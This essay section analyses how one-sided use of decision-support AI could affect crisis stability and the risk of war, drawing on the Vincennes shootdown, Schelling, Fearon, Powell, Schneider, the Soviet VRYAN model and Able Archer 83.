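On 3 July 1988, near the end of the Iran-Iraq War, the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computerised combat system, Aegis, tracked ships and aircraft and guided missiles against them. Iran had nothing comparable, so the case partly resembles one-sided decision support. But Aegis did not simulate an opponent or compare plans, and a captain defending his ship has far less time than a planning staff.

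The Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used, while the Vincennes was in a gun battle with Iranian boats. The ship's Aegis system detected the plane almost at once and recorded it climbing steadily along a civilian air route and transmitting a civilian identification code. The plane was at about 12,000 feet and still climbing when the ship fired, about seven minutes after take-off.

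The crew told their captain, William Rogers, something different. One operator reported a military code that the Americans associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. He had probably picked it up from another aircraft at Bandar Abbas, because he had left his equipment set to that spot. Others called out that the aircraft was descending and speeding up, as if to attack. The ship's large screens did not show altitude, so operators had to compare successive numbers on a small display to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. Most of the radio warnings were on a military frequency that an airliner could not receive.

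Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US Navy's investigation, found that Aegis had worked as designed. His report pointed to stress and to the crew's unconscious tendency to fit the data to the attack they expected. Rogers had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. He also knew that waiting could be deadly, because a year earlier Iraqi missiles had killed 37 sailors on the American frigate Stark, whose crew had not fired in its defence.

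The computer had the correct answer well before the captain needed it, so slow analysis was not the problem. The error arose between the consoles and the captain, who had too little time to discover it. But time pressure alone doesn't explain the mistake. The captain of the Sides, a nearby frigate with a less advanced system, judged the same aircraft no threat to his ship. The comparison is imperfect because he wasn't in a gun battle.

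The imbalance mattered more after the shootdown than before it, because the United States had to persuade Iran that such an advanced ship had mistaken an airliner for a fighter. It is hard to blame the imbalance for the shootdown itself, since a crew with older equipment might have made the same error and a matching system on Iran's side would not have saved the passengers.

Iran did not believe the American explanation and called the attack deliberate. Its foreign minister, Ali Akbar Velayati, made that charge at the UN Security Council. American officials had weakened their case by first claiming that the airliner was descending and outside its route. Several Iranian leaders seem to have concluded that Washington was ready to do whatever was necessary to stop Iran from winning.

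Iran accepted a ceasefire two weeks after the attack, and the fighting stopped on 20 August. In a letter to the United Nations, President Ali Khamenei cited the airliner as evidence of how far the war had spread. Iran had other strong reasons to stop. Iraq had recaptured the Faw peninsula in April and was advancing elsewhere using chemical weapons. Iraqi missiles had hit Tehran, the US Navy had destroyed several Iranian vessels in a single day that spring, and Iran was running out of money and volunteers. The shootdown probably strengthened leaders who already wanted to end the war.

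Iran mistook an accident for deliberate escalation, and the mistake helped to end the war instead of widening it. It had that effect because Iran was exhausted after eight years of fighting and could do little to the US Navy. The same mistake might have had the opposite effect on a government with fresh forces and a good target within reach. Iran had both in July 2026, and its missiles hit the air base in Jordan.

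### Whether faster analysis gives leaders more time

Decision-support AI might also calm a crisis by easing this shortage of time. If software does in two hours what used to take a staff fourteen, leaders have twelve more hours to think, consult allies and ask the other side what it wants. The time saved could be more useful to a government facing a blockade, which may have days to decide, than to Rogers, who had only minutes.

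*How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) draws on a workshop for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. Technology and regional experts discussed an imagined Chinese blockade of Taiwan. Chivvis and Kavanagh accept that AI could save valuable analytic time, but the discussions suggested several ways it might slow decisions down.

One was the effort of checking the advice. The experts were offered a hypothetical assistant, much like the tool in the strait, that would propose military options and explain their likely consequences. They immediately wanted to know how it worked and why it made its recommendations, and to weigh its advice against that of the human experts in the room. The assistant's advice gave them more to read and discuss.

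The opponent's AI could cause further delay. The group considered a fake video of Chinese forces arresting Taiwan's president, which could lead the public to demand a tougher American response before anyone had disproved it. The experts also found Chinese moves harder to interpret when they could not tell whether a person or a machine had chosen them. A side without AI would face these problems with no help for its own analysis, so one-sided adoption could further slow the government that was already slower. This is an inference, because the workshop assumed that AI had spread widely.

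Chivvis and Kavanagh write that delay could lose the United States the initiative, but that an AI assistant may be worth the hours it takes if it challenges a favoured plan or adds a neglected option. People who are short of time may stop questioning the assistant. One expert compared having an AI at a meeting to having Henry Kissinger there, and a junior analyst might hesitate to contradict either. The AI's advice may also change as time runs out, as GPT-5.2's choices did in Payne's games with a deadline.

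This kind of workshop can reveal problems but cannot measure how long decisions take. This one had no comparison group working without AI, and the experts were encountering an imaginary assistant for the first time. Officers who use Maven every day may no longer ask how it works. Chivvis and Kavanagh argue that users should learn a tool's limits before a crisis, while they have time. Such training might let staff check advice faster, or it might make them comfortable enough to skip checking it.

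Even when a tool saves time, the other side benefits only if the side that owns it waits before acting. In the strait, the escorts have to be in place within 24 hours and need 6 hours to sail, so headquarters must give the order by hour 18. Suppose headquarters asks the neighbour at the outset what the fleet is for, and the answer takes 12 hours. Without the tool, 14 hours of analysis and 4 of discussion lead to an order at hour 18, six hours after the answer arrives. The tool cuts the analysis to 2 hours, so the ministers can talk for 16 hours and still have the answer before they decide. But if they talk for their usual 4 hours, the order goes out at hour 6, and the escorts reach the strait at hour 12, just as the neighbour replies.

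## Reasons to strike first

A government that cannot keep up with its rival's moves may strike first because it fears an attack, expects to be weaker later, or sees a chance to destroy the systems that give its rival an advantage. The arguments for these motives come from work on nuclear forces, rising powers and computer networks, so applying them to a planning tool that only one side has is an inference. The arguments also differ on whether the imbalance is what makes a crisis dangerous.

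### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

The American economist Thomas Schelling analysed the fear of attack in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958), a RAND paper that became a chapter of his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980). In his example, a householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

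The argument, when applied to governments, assumes that each prefers peace even to a successful surprise attack, but would rather strike than be struck. Each sees some chance that the other will attack anyway, irrationally or by mistake, and knows that the other has the same worry. It seems to follow that each side's fear will increase the other's until one of them attacks.

Schelling found that this does not follow if both sides calculate. In his example, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being surprised −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. A government therefore does better by attacking once it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to attack. If each side has a 20% chance of attacking irrationally, both know that neither has a reason to strike, and worrying about the other's worries adds no danger. If the chance is 80% on one side and 20% on the other, the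 calmer government attacks in self-defence, and its rival, expecting this, attacks too. In this example, mutual fear either adds no danger or makes war certain, and war is certain even if only one government is likely to attack irrationally.

In that example, both sides are fast enough to surprise each other. Suppose instead that only side A can surprise its opponent, because its software helps it prepare an attack unnoticed and warns it of any attack by side B. B can then achieve no more than a simultaneous attack, worth 0, so it strikes only if it thinks A is more than two-thirds likely to attack. A has no reason to strike out of fear, because it would have warning of an attack by B.

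| Who can surprise the other | A strikes out of fear | B strikes out of fear |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Never | Never |
| Only A | Never | If an attack by A seems more than 67% likely |
| Both | If an attack by B seems more than 50% likely | If an attack by A seems more than 50% likely |

Fear can therefore start a war when only one side is fast, but the slow side must suspect an attack more strongly than it would need to if both were fast. If each government puts the chance of an attack at 60%, fear leads to war only when both are fast. In that case, by the calculation used earlier to compare the four cases, the imbalance itself lowers the risk by 50 percentage points. At 70%, one fast side is enough for fear to lead to war, and the imbalance raises the risk by 50 points.

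A simpler measure of stability can miss this danger. *The Strategic Nuclear Balance during the Cold War*, a university course page, multiplies what each side would lose by striking second instead of first. The product is zero whenever one side would lose nothing. This is the case when only A can launch a surprise attack, even though B may still attack out of fear.

The main objection is that two governments that both prefer peace should be able to keep it. Fearon treats this as a coordination problem that communication should solve, and finds it far-fetched that two states would fail to solve it. Powell (1989), in *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, identified four general conditions under which a crisis is completely stable even though striking first brings an advantage. History also gives less reason to fear preemptive war than one might expect. The political scientist Dan Reiter argued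 in 1995 that such wars, which a state starts because it expects an imminent attack, almost never happen. According to Fearon, European leaders in July 1914 held extreme views about the advantage of striking first, but that advantage became a concern only late in the crisis, and striking first also had political disadvantages.

Schelling described how fear can grow in stages through mistakes rather than decisions. A warning system can miss an attacking plane or mistake a seagull for one. A government that feels more threatened will accept weaker evidence of an attack, which makes it more likely to retaliate after a false alarm. That puts its rival in more danger, so the rival lowers its own standard of evidence.

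This spiral requires both sides to be nervous, though not both to be fast, and its size depends on how strongly each reacts. Suppose a scare raises the unequipped side's risk of attacking by mistake by 4 percentage points, and each side's risk then rises by half a point for every point the other's rises. The unequipped side's risk ends up 5.3 points higher in total. If that side has no time to check its reports and reacts three times as strongly, the increase reaches 16 points. If the equipped side's tool is good enough that the equipped side does not react at all, the increase stays at 4 points.

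### Less room for a settlement

Fearon gives the advantage of striking first a more modest role. It leaves less room for a settlement, which makes other causes of war worse. Suppose two states have an even chance of winning a war that would cost each of them a tenth of the prize. Both prefer any settlement that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 of the prize to war. If a tool raises A's chance of winning to 0.6 when A attacks first, A will refuse anything below 0.5, which removes half of that range. If B gets the same advantage, B will also insist on at least 0.5, and only an even split remains.

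Each tool narrows the range of settlements both sides would accept by the same amount, so the imbalance itself does not narrow it further. But when the range is narrow, a government that is unsure what its rival would accept can more easily demand too much.

### Fighting before the balance shifts

A government that decides not to strike first gives its rival the chance to do so. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that this has the same effect as a sudden shift in power towards the rival. A new capability can shift power more slowly, and a state that attacks to prevent its own decline is fighting a preventive war.

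In this argument, the balance of power is about to shift against one state. Its rival cannot commit to not using its new advantage, because no authority above governments can enforce such a promise. The declining state will fight if waiting would leave it worse off than fighting, even with the largest concession its rival can make today.

Suppose the prize in dispute is worth 1 now and 9 later. The unequipped side has an even chance of winning both by going to war today, and war would reduce its payoff by 1, so fighting now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4. Once the rival's planning tool is in service, the unequipped side's chance of winning will fall to 0.3. A later war would be worth 0.3 × 9 − 1 = 1.7, so the rival will offer no more than 1.7 of the later prize. Even if the rival gives up all of the present prize to keep the peace, waiting yields only 1 + 1.7 = 2.7, so the unequipped side fights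 now.

If the unequipped side's later chance of winning is q, waiting is worth at most 1 + (9q − 1), or 9q. That reaches 4 when q is about 0.44. Peace is therefore possible if the tool lowers that side's chance of winning by five percentage points, but not if it lowers it by twenty.

If the rival would also lose 1 by fighting, it too would expect 4 from war, so both sides would do better under an agreement that gave the unequipped side 4.5 in total and the rival 5.5. But *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, explains that both sides know the rising state's guarantee would be worthless once it was dominant. The declining state attacks because, in Fearon's words, "it fears the peace it will have to accept". Better information would not help, because the two governments already agree about the odds.

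Increasing the unequipped side's losses from war has little effect at first. If those losses were 2 instead of 1, fighting now would be worth 3 and waiting at most 1.7. The gap would be the same because higher losses also weaken the unequipped side's position in later bargaining, which reduces the value of waiting by as much as the value of fighting now. It prefers to wait, whatever the rival offers later, only when its losses from war would exceed 4. A rival whose nuclear weapons could survive an attack could easily inflict such losses.

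The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. In Powell's general condition, war follows when the change in power within one period is larger than what the two sides would save by not fighting. Suppose the unequipped side's chance of winning fell by 0.05 a year until it reached 0.3, and that in every year the current prize was worth 1 and the future 9. The rival could then keep the peace each year by conceding only part of that year's prize. The total loss of power is the same as in the original example, but it never happens fast enough to make war worthwhile.

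Scholars disagree about how often such shifts cause wars. Fearon quotes the historian A.J.P. Taylor, who held that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 "started as a preventive war". Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, consider large and rapid economic shifts extremely rare, although a military technology might spread faster than an economy grows. Fearon takes a middle position on 1914. German leaders feared the growth of Russian power, and Russia could not credibly promise restraint in the Balkans once it was stronger. But they also seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia, so the fear of decline probably made them more willing to risk war rather than directly causing it.

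### Whether software can shift power that much

The argument for preventive war is weak when nobody can see the advantage a tool gives. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count, and that estimates of its capabilities are often wrong. A rival may also copy the software, and some analysts it cites think espionage could make any lead short-lived. The paper is about AI far more capable than people, but both points apply at least as well to a planning tool.

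These objections are weaker than they look, because the unequipped side does not need to be sure of a real and lasting disadvantage to strike first. In the example, its chance of winning would stay at 0.5 if the tool turned out to be useless or if the unequipped side could copy it before the lead mattered. That side still fights unless it thinks there is at least a 72% chance that one or the other will happen.

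The assumed drop in the chance of winning, from 0.5 to 0.3, is a better reason for doubt. Nobody has shown that a planning tool changes the odds of winning a war by that much, and faster mission analysis is weak evidence of who would win. Rendall and colleagues also find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, though they do not rule it out, since Washington risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba.

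This reason for war depends on the imbalance, because power would not shift if both sides acquired equally good tools at the same time, or if neither did. The danger is greatest before the tool is fully in service, because after that the unequipped side has lost its best chance to attack.

### The capability-vulnerability paradox

The unequipped side could attack the tool itself instead of attacking before it arrives. Jacquelyn Schneider calls this argument the capability-vulnerability paradox. She developed it in *Digitally-Enabled Warfare* (Schneider, 2016) and returned to it in a 2019 article on military revolutions.

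Digital systems make armed forces more effective, but they also create targets. The weaker side has a reason to strike the stronger side's networks early, because it knows it will lose unless it can cripple them. The stronger side knows it cannot fight well without those networks, so it has a reason to destroy the weaker side's means of attacking them. Both therefore have reasons to strike first, even though one is far more powerful.

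Schneider gives the example of the SA-3, an old Soviet anti-aircraft missile. Its makers advertised a 50% chance of hitting with the original analogue equipment and 72% to 99% after a digital upgrade. But the upgraded radar connects to a network that an enemy can attack, and operators who learn only the automated version may be unable to recognise or correct a deception. In 2007, Israeli aircraft crossed Syrian airspace and Syria's air defences did not react. Later reports suggested that a cyberattack had shut down the upgraded systems.

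Schneider distinguishes armed forces that use digital systems but can fight without them from those that depend on them. She considers the first arrangement more stable, provided the networks are hard to attack. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that an attack on the equipped side's network has a 70% chance of disabling it. The attack would then have a 70% chance of leaving that side unable to fight if it depends on the network, but a side that can fight without the network could still respond.

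| Equipped side | Chance of winning with the network | Without it | If the enemy attacks the network first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can fight without the tool | 80% | 60% | 66% |
| Depends on the tool | 90% | 30% | 48% |

Dependence raises the equipped side's chance of winning by ten points while the network works, but it also raises the value of attacking first from 14 points to 42. In Fearon's calculation, if each side would lose the equivalent of a tenth of the prize by fighting, there is some room for a settlement when that value is 14 points but none when it is 42.

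A headquarters can come to depend on decision-support AI without deciding to. When a small cell using Maven does the targeting work of a much larger one, the army needs far fewer staff, but it may have no one left who can do the work by hand. A tool for slow planning, such as Thunderforge, is a less tempting target than Maven. If an attack shut it down for a week, planners would lose time, but aircraft and ships could still carry out existing plans.

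Schneider compares digital networks to oil. Engines made armed forces more powerful but also dependent on fuel, and the American oil embargo was a major factor in Japan's decision to attack Pearl Harbor. The comparison supports the idea that dependence can lead to an early attack, but Japan had already lost its American oil, so it was under more pressure than a headquarters whose software still works.

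The argument also assumes that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace, which Schneider said might change. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) argues that cyber capabilities lead to escalation only under some political conditions, and lists "pressure release" among the possible effects. A government that can quietly disrupt its rival's software might feel less need to bomb its rival. Analysts also dispute how decisive such operations are in war, according to War on the Rocks. If the side without AI doubts that a cyberattack would work, it has less reason to start a war with one, although it could still fire missiles at data centres.

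The United States, the more digital side, struck Iran first in 2026. That fits half of the paradox, but almost no public evidence shows whether fear for American networks influenced the decision. If both sides depended on digital systems, each would have a target to attack and a network to protect, so the vulnerability comes from each side's own dependence. The imbalance between the sides explains the weaker side's desperation.

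### Conventional attacks on nuclear command

The systems that supply data to a planning tool may also serve nuclear forces. James Acton, a nuclear policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, calls this overlap "entanglement". For example, a satellite that detects missile launches can help direct conventional air defences and also warn of a nuclear attack. If the side without AI destroys the satellite to deprive the enemy's software of data, the enemy's leaders may conclude that a nuclear strike is coming.

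In Barry Posen's Cold War scenario, NATO unintentionally created the same danger. Decision-support AI could make such a mistake more likely by speeding up the choice of targets. If a force strikes 1,000 targets in a day and one in 200 also serves the enemy's nuclear command, it hits five such targets before the enemy's leaders have had a day to ask what it intends. The software could help the force avoid these sites, but only if someone had identified them and marked them as off limits.

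The 2026 war did not test the danger that rapid strikes could damage a nuclear power's warning systems, because Iran had no nuclear weapons. When only one side has decision-support AI, it can strike faster than the other side can interpret the attacks, and the side without it may also have fewer ways to hit conventional targets selectively. The danger does not depend entirely on this imbalance, since two nuclear powers that both have the AI could damage each other's warning systems just as quickly.

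### Finding hidden nuclear forces

Submarines and mobile missile launchers deter attack because an enemy cannot find them all at once. AI might change that by searching satellite images, radar signals and underwater recordings for traces that human analysts miss. Finding them is mainly a task for sensors and recognition software, but a planning tool could combine the results and propose an attack.

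An attacker would need extraordinary accuracy to prevent nuclear retaliation. If a country has 30 mobile launchers and its enemy can find and destroy each with a probability of 95%, the chance of destroying all 30 is only 21%. At 99% the chance rises to 74%, which leaves about a one in four risk of retaliation. The calculation assumes that failures are independent, but a good decoy or a jammed satellite could save many launchers at once.

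For the country that owns the launchers, however, a 21% chance of losing its whole deterrent could be reason enough to scatter its missiles, let local commanders fire them or consider using them early. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018), a RAND study, warned that a tracking system needs only to seem capable to be destabilising, and that one that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that does.

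Geist and Lohn drew on three workshops in 2017, in which specialists disagreed about whether AI could track an enemy's nuclear forces. A group of mostly nuclear-security experts thought it could. Another group, which included a prominent AI researcher, thought the target country could fool the software with manipulated data. Policy specialists at a later workshop suggested attacking the sensors and communications instead of the AI. That would protect the launchers but could create the confusion that Acton describes.

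Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, accepted that machine learning could in principle help find launchers and submarines, but stressed that an attacker would have to track them until its weapons arrived. They also worried that the weaker side might take greater risks with automation and, if it were losing the conventional contest, rely more heavily on nuclear weapons. Geist and Lohn saw Status-6, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that Russia revealed in 2015, as such a response. They attributed it to Russian concern about American targeting and missile defences, which Russia could not match.

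Experts still disagree about whether AI could let a country strike first and escape nuclear retaliation. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, cite analysts who fear that advanced AI could find submarines and mobile launchers or enable missile defences to stop every incoming missile. They also cite a 2025 chapter in which Fearon argues that countermeasures would work even against AI far more intelligent than people, and other work suggesting that AI might make some nuclear forces harder to destroy. Rendall and colleagues conclude that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make governments quick to fire in a crisis.

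If neither side had decision-support AI, hidden forces would stay about as safe as they are now. If only one side had it, the other would have more reason to fear losing its deterrent. If both had it, each could have that fear and be tempted to strike first, as in Schelling's case where both sides are fast. Giving the same software to the side without it would therefore make a crisis safer only if the software were better at hiding launchers than at finding them.

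## Feedback loops between the tool and the crisis

A government that suspects an attack usually takes precautions, which can change what its enemy does. In the example of the strait, suppose headquarters puts its air defences on alert because its software has estimated a small risk of attack. The neighbour notices and puts its own ships on alert. Headquarters then receives reports of those ships, and the software uses them to update its estimate.

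In this feedback loop, the tool's output changes what its owner does, the opponent reacts, and the reaction returns to the tool as data. This does no harm if the software or the staff identify the data as a response to the owner's own actions. Otherwise, the owner can become alarmed by behaviour that it provoked.

### How replies turn into evidence

Suppose the tool initially estimates a 5% chance of attack, or odds of 1 to 19. Records of past crises suggest that an enemy is three times as likely to raise its alert level when it is planning an attack as when it is not, so the tool triples the odds each time the enemy raises its alert level.

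| Enemy alerts so far | Odds of an attack | Estimate if each alert counts as fresh evidence | Estimate if each alert counts as a reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 19 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 3 to 19 | 14% | 5% |
| 2 | 9 to 19 | 32% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 to 19 | 59% | 5% |
| 4 | 81 to 19 | 81% | 5% |

If the neighbour raised its alert four times only because headquarters had raised its own, it would have done so whether or not it was planning an attack. Its alerts are then not evidence about its plans, and the estimate should stay at 5%. The mistaken estimate, which treats them as evidence, passes both tipping points from the earlier crisis-stability example, 20% at the second alert and 50% at the third.

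The factor of three may be accurate for unprovoked alerts, but applying it to alerts that headquarters provoked is a mistake. Software that identified three of the four alerts as replies would reach only 14%, so even imperfect software could prevent most of the harm.

The tool needs a record of what its owner has done, including in secret, and a government may not have compiled one. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a formerly top-secret review for the White House, reported that many US officials could not match their own forces' secret activity in the early 1980s with Soviet activity that might have been a response. American commanders had a great deal of freedom in how they exercised their forces, and some did so more aggressively than others.

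People can make the same mistake without software. If only headquarters has a faulty tool, only its estimate of the risk of war rises. If both sides have one, both estimates rise and each new alert can provoke another. Judging by the earlier comparison of the four cases, the danger comes mainly from each faulty tool rather than from the imbalance. The imbalance could still matter, because a neighbour that has never used such software may not suspect that its routine precautions are raising the other side's estimate.

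### The Soviet VRYAN model

The review also describes VRYAN, a Soviet computer model whose name is a Russian acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack". Many documents call it RYAN. The KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, developed the model in the mid-1970s and began using it in 1979. The KGB had reportedly told the Politburo, the country's ruling committee, that it could no longer assess the balance between the superpowers without such a model.

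VRYAN contained 40,000 weighted elements, reportedly based on the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had been decisive in the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning agency supplied secret figures on the budget, the workforce and currency reserves. The Politburo reportedly received results once a month. The Advisory Board suspected that a model presented as a scientific measure of the balance appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers.

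The model set the combined power of the United States at 100. Its experts thought the Soviet Union would be safe from an American first strike at 60 and would have a comfortable margin at 70. By 1984 the Soviet score was 45. If it fell below 40, the KGB and the military leadership were to tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. A partly redacted passage also mentions a pre-emptive Soviet attack within a few weeks of that point. But the Advisory Board found no evidence that the Politburo had based any plans on the model, which apparently was not linked to military operational plans either.

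Because the model always scored American power as 100, the Soviet score could fall even if the Soviet Union lost nothing. A 12.5% increase in American power would have lowered it from 45 to 40. The model would therefore have treated an American build-up as growing danger, even if the build-up was a response to Soviet weapons.

The large number of elements would have reduced the effect of independent errors, but not of an error that affected every element. If 40,000 equally important figures each had an independent error of about 20%, the errors would nearly cancel out, leaving an error of about 0.1% in the total. But if the weights made every Soviet strength look 12% smaller than it was, a true score of 45 would have come out as 39.6, below the danger line. Choosing factors for their importance in a war that ended in 1945 could easily have caused such an error.

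VRYAN's only assumption about its opponent was that the United States might attack if it ever gained decisive superiority. It did not simulate American moves. Under this assumption, a measure of Soviet weakness was also a measure of danger. Fischer (1997), in *A Cold War Conundrum*, reports that in early 1981 a KGB computer program had already estimated that the Soviet Union was in effect losing the Cold War.

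The side with the model therefore felt weaker than its opponent. A tool that helps one side see more does not necessarily make that side less fearful, because it can also remind its owner every month of its own decline. This is only a partial case of one-sided adoption, since the United States had better computers and plenty of warning systems, although none of the accounts describes an American index that served the same purpose.

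### Officers who reported what Moscow wanted to hear

From 1981 the KGB also told its officers abroad to look for signs of a coming attack. In May 1981 its chairman, Yuri Andropov, told a KGB conference that the new US administration was preparing for war and that a nuclear first strike was possible. Andropov became Soviet leader in 1982. In February 1983 Moscow ordered KGB stations in NATO countries to report every two weeks, even if they had found nothing new.

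Officers had to watch for sensible signs, such as NATO war plans and movements of nuclear weapons, and for stranger ones, such as blood drives, the mass slaughter of livestock and the movement of money, jewellery and rare paintings. By 1986 the list had grown to 292 indicators, according to Schaefer, Jones and Fischer in *Forecasting Nuclear War*, a collection of files from the Stasi, East Germany's security service, with essays on them. The Stasi could cover 226 of the indicators to some degree. Some indicators mirrored how the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, would itself have prepared for war.

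The KGB officers in London who worked on the task did not believe an attack was near, but they sent alarming material anyway because Moscow kept asking for it. In March 1984 the head of the station had an officer forward a British newspaper story about a cruise missile exercise as a top-priority cable, marked strategically important. A junior officer sent another urgent message after listening to a BBC report. The station also passed on news of a local campaign for blood donors, which Moscow praised as especially interesting.

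The reports usually arrived without context or a specific source, so a newspaper story could look like secret intelligence. The Advisory Board calls this a "self-reinforcing cycle", in which the leaders' fear produced more reports, which added to the fear. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, described it in much the same way. The cycle could continue without any action by the United States, because Moscow and its own officers were reacting to each other.

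A slower loop did involve the opponent. The Soviet Union had aimed SS-20 missiles at Western Europe, and NATO decided to counter them with American Pershing II and cruise missiles. The Advisory Board thinks Soviet leaders may have seen this decision as another step towards a first strike rather than a response to the SS-20s. If so, they made the same mistake as in the arithmetic above, because they counted a response to their own action as new evidence. They also had poor data. Warsaw Pact sources believed the Pershing II had a range of 2,500 kilometres, enough to hit Moscow from West Germany with about eight minutes' warning. Its actual range was 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow.

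### Able Archer 83

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which headquarters practised releasing nuclear weapons. That year's exercise tested new release procedures, and imaginary forces moved step by step from normal readiness to general alert in its messages. In earlier years, those forces had been on general alert throughout. Some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads.

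According to the Advisory Board, the Soviet reaction was unprecedented for such an exercise. Air units in East Germany and Poland went on alert, and helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage sites to the units that would use them. Most flying stopped from 4 to 10 November, probably to have as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. On 8 or 9 November Moscow told its stations in Western Europe to report on the increased alert status of American bases.

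American intelligence in Europe noticed that some Soviet air units had raised their readiness, but its air force intelligence chief, Leonard Perroots, recommended that US forces not raise theirs in response. Because they did not, KGB officers outside the bases could not report the increased alert that Moscow had told them to look for, and the feedback loop stopped.

Perroots made this decision without knowing what the Soviet alert meant, and its full extent became known only two weeks after the exercise ended. The Advisory Board calls the decision fortuitous and ill-informed. The Americans stayed calm in 1983 because they did not know enough about the alert, and better information might have made them act. If both sides had had modern decision-support AI, a tool that combined reports from every base might have shown Perroots the whole alert within hours. It could have attributed the alert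 to fear of the exercise, or it could have ranked a matching American alert as the safest response.

### How real the war scare was

Two American intelligence assessments in 1984 concluded that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent war and that their warnings were propaganda. The Advisory Board disagreed in 1990, after reading hundreds of documents and conducting more than 75 interviews. It had little doubt that Able Archer had genuinely worried the Soviets, though it found the depth of their concern hard to gauge.

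One argument that Soviet fear was real is that the precautions were expensive. In 1984, for the first time since 1968, the army did not lend its trucks and soldiers for the harvest. Factories switched from making tractors to making tanks. William Casey, the director of central intelligence, told President Reagan in June 1984 that such costs made Soviet expressions of concern more believable, since a government that only wanted to frighten Western voters could have relied on speeches.

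*The War Scare That Wasn't* (Simon Miles, 2020) argues that fear of a surprise attack never reached the top Soviet leaders. The Politburo's first meeting after the exercise, on 15 November, dealt only with domestic matters. It had held an emergency session in September after a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner, so it presumably would have met if it had expected a nuclear attack. Mikhail Gorbachev, then a member, said the exercise never came to the Politburo's attention, and the first deputy foreign minister had not heard of it either.

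Miles also doubts that VRYAN could have raised the alarm. About a month before Able Archer, Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, told the Stasi that the "central and fundamental decisions have yet to be taken". Researchers were still arguing about which signs to include. Markus Wolf, who ran East German foreign intelligence, considered the project a waste of time. Soviet officials generally had little faith in such systems, and one pointed out that American computers often mistook flocks of geese for Soviet missiles.

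The sources also disagree about when the alert ended. Miles puts the end on 9 November, the day the exercise moved on to nuclear weapons. A government that expected a real attack under cover of the exercise would hardly have relaxed then. But the Advisory Board says that flights were suspended until 10 November and that the alert ended by the 11th. If the Board is right, this argument is considerably weaker.

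Each account has gaps in its evidence. The Advisory Board relied on Western intelligence and on defectors, and Miles traces most later versions of the story back to Gordievsky alone. Miles uses archives from several Warsaw Pact countries, but the KGB's archives have never been generally open. Many of his Soviet witnesses spoke years later and had reasons to present themselves as calm. Nobody has yet found a KGB report on the indicators from November 1983.

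Part of the disagreement may come from using one name for two things. The review describes a working model that compared national strength, with numerical weights. The Stasi files describe an unfinished list of warning signs that apparently had no weights or ranking. If these were separate parts of one programme, the Politburo could have been receiving unfavourable scores from the strength model in 1983 while the list was still, as Miles says, a research project. This is an inference, because none of the accounts explains how the two were related.

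Most likely, parts of the Soviet armed forces and intelligence services were genuinely worried, but the leadership had no plan to strike first. Andropov had told the head of the Stasi in July 1981 that the United States was preparing for war but was "not willing to start a war". He thought it wanted enough superiority to force the Soviet Union to give in without fighting. Even Fischer, in his later essay on the Stasi files, describes the Soviets as nervous "but not to the point of shaking in their boots".

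There is even less evidence that the model changed decisions. The Advisory Board could not tell how far the model influenced the Politburo. In a 1988 estimate, American intelligence analysts considered it possible that the model's results had contributed to the KGB's sense of urgency, but their claim was about the KGB, not the country's leaders. The score of 45 and the best-documented London reports date from 1984, so they cannot have caused the alert in November 1983.

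The order of events suggests that the fear came before the programme. By October 1980 the Soviet navy had already shortened the time its on-duty missile submarines needed to prepare a launch. Soviet leaders had lived through the German surprise attack of 1941, and in 1980 they were openly describing American policy as aggressive. The programme then sustained this fear with a staff, a budget and a steady supply of reports. A modern tool could likewise sustain a suspicion its owner already has, even if the tool would never have raised it.

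### Trust inside headquarters

The London officers sent reports they did not believe because their superiors wanted them. Decision-support AI can create a loop inside a headquarters in a different way, if staff trust its output so much that they stop checking it.

Suppose a tool and an analyst working alone each give a false warning of attack in 10% of quiet weeks. If their errors are independent and headquarters acts only when both agree, it will act on a false warning in 1% of quiet weeks. That rate would be higher if the analyst saw the tool's warning first and sometimes accepted it without checking.

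| Share of warnings the analyst accepts unchecked | False warnings the analyst confirms | Quiet weeks in which headquarters acts on a false warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1.0% |
| Half | 55% | 5.5% |
| Nine in ten | 91% | 9.1% |

An analyst who confirms nine in ten of the tool's false warnings provides almost no protection, though the commander still sees two signatures on the warning. A feedback loop forms if headquarters judges the tool by how often analysts agree with it. As analysts check less, the tool's record seems to improve even though the software hasn't changed, and the better record gives them a reason to check even less. The damage is greater if the developers also train the next version on warnings that analysts have confirmed, because the tool's old mistakes then become examples of correct answers.

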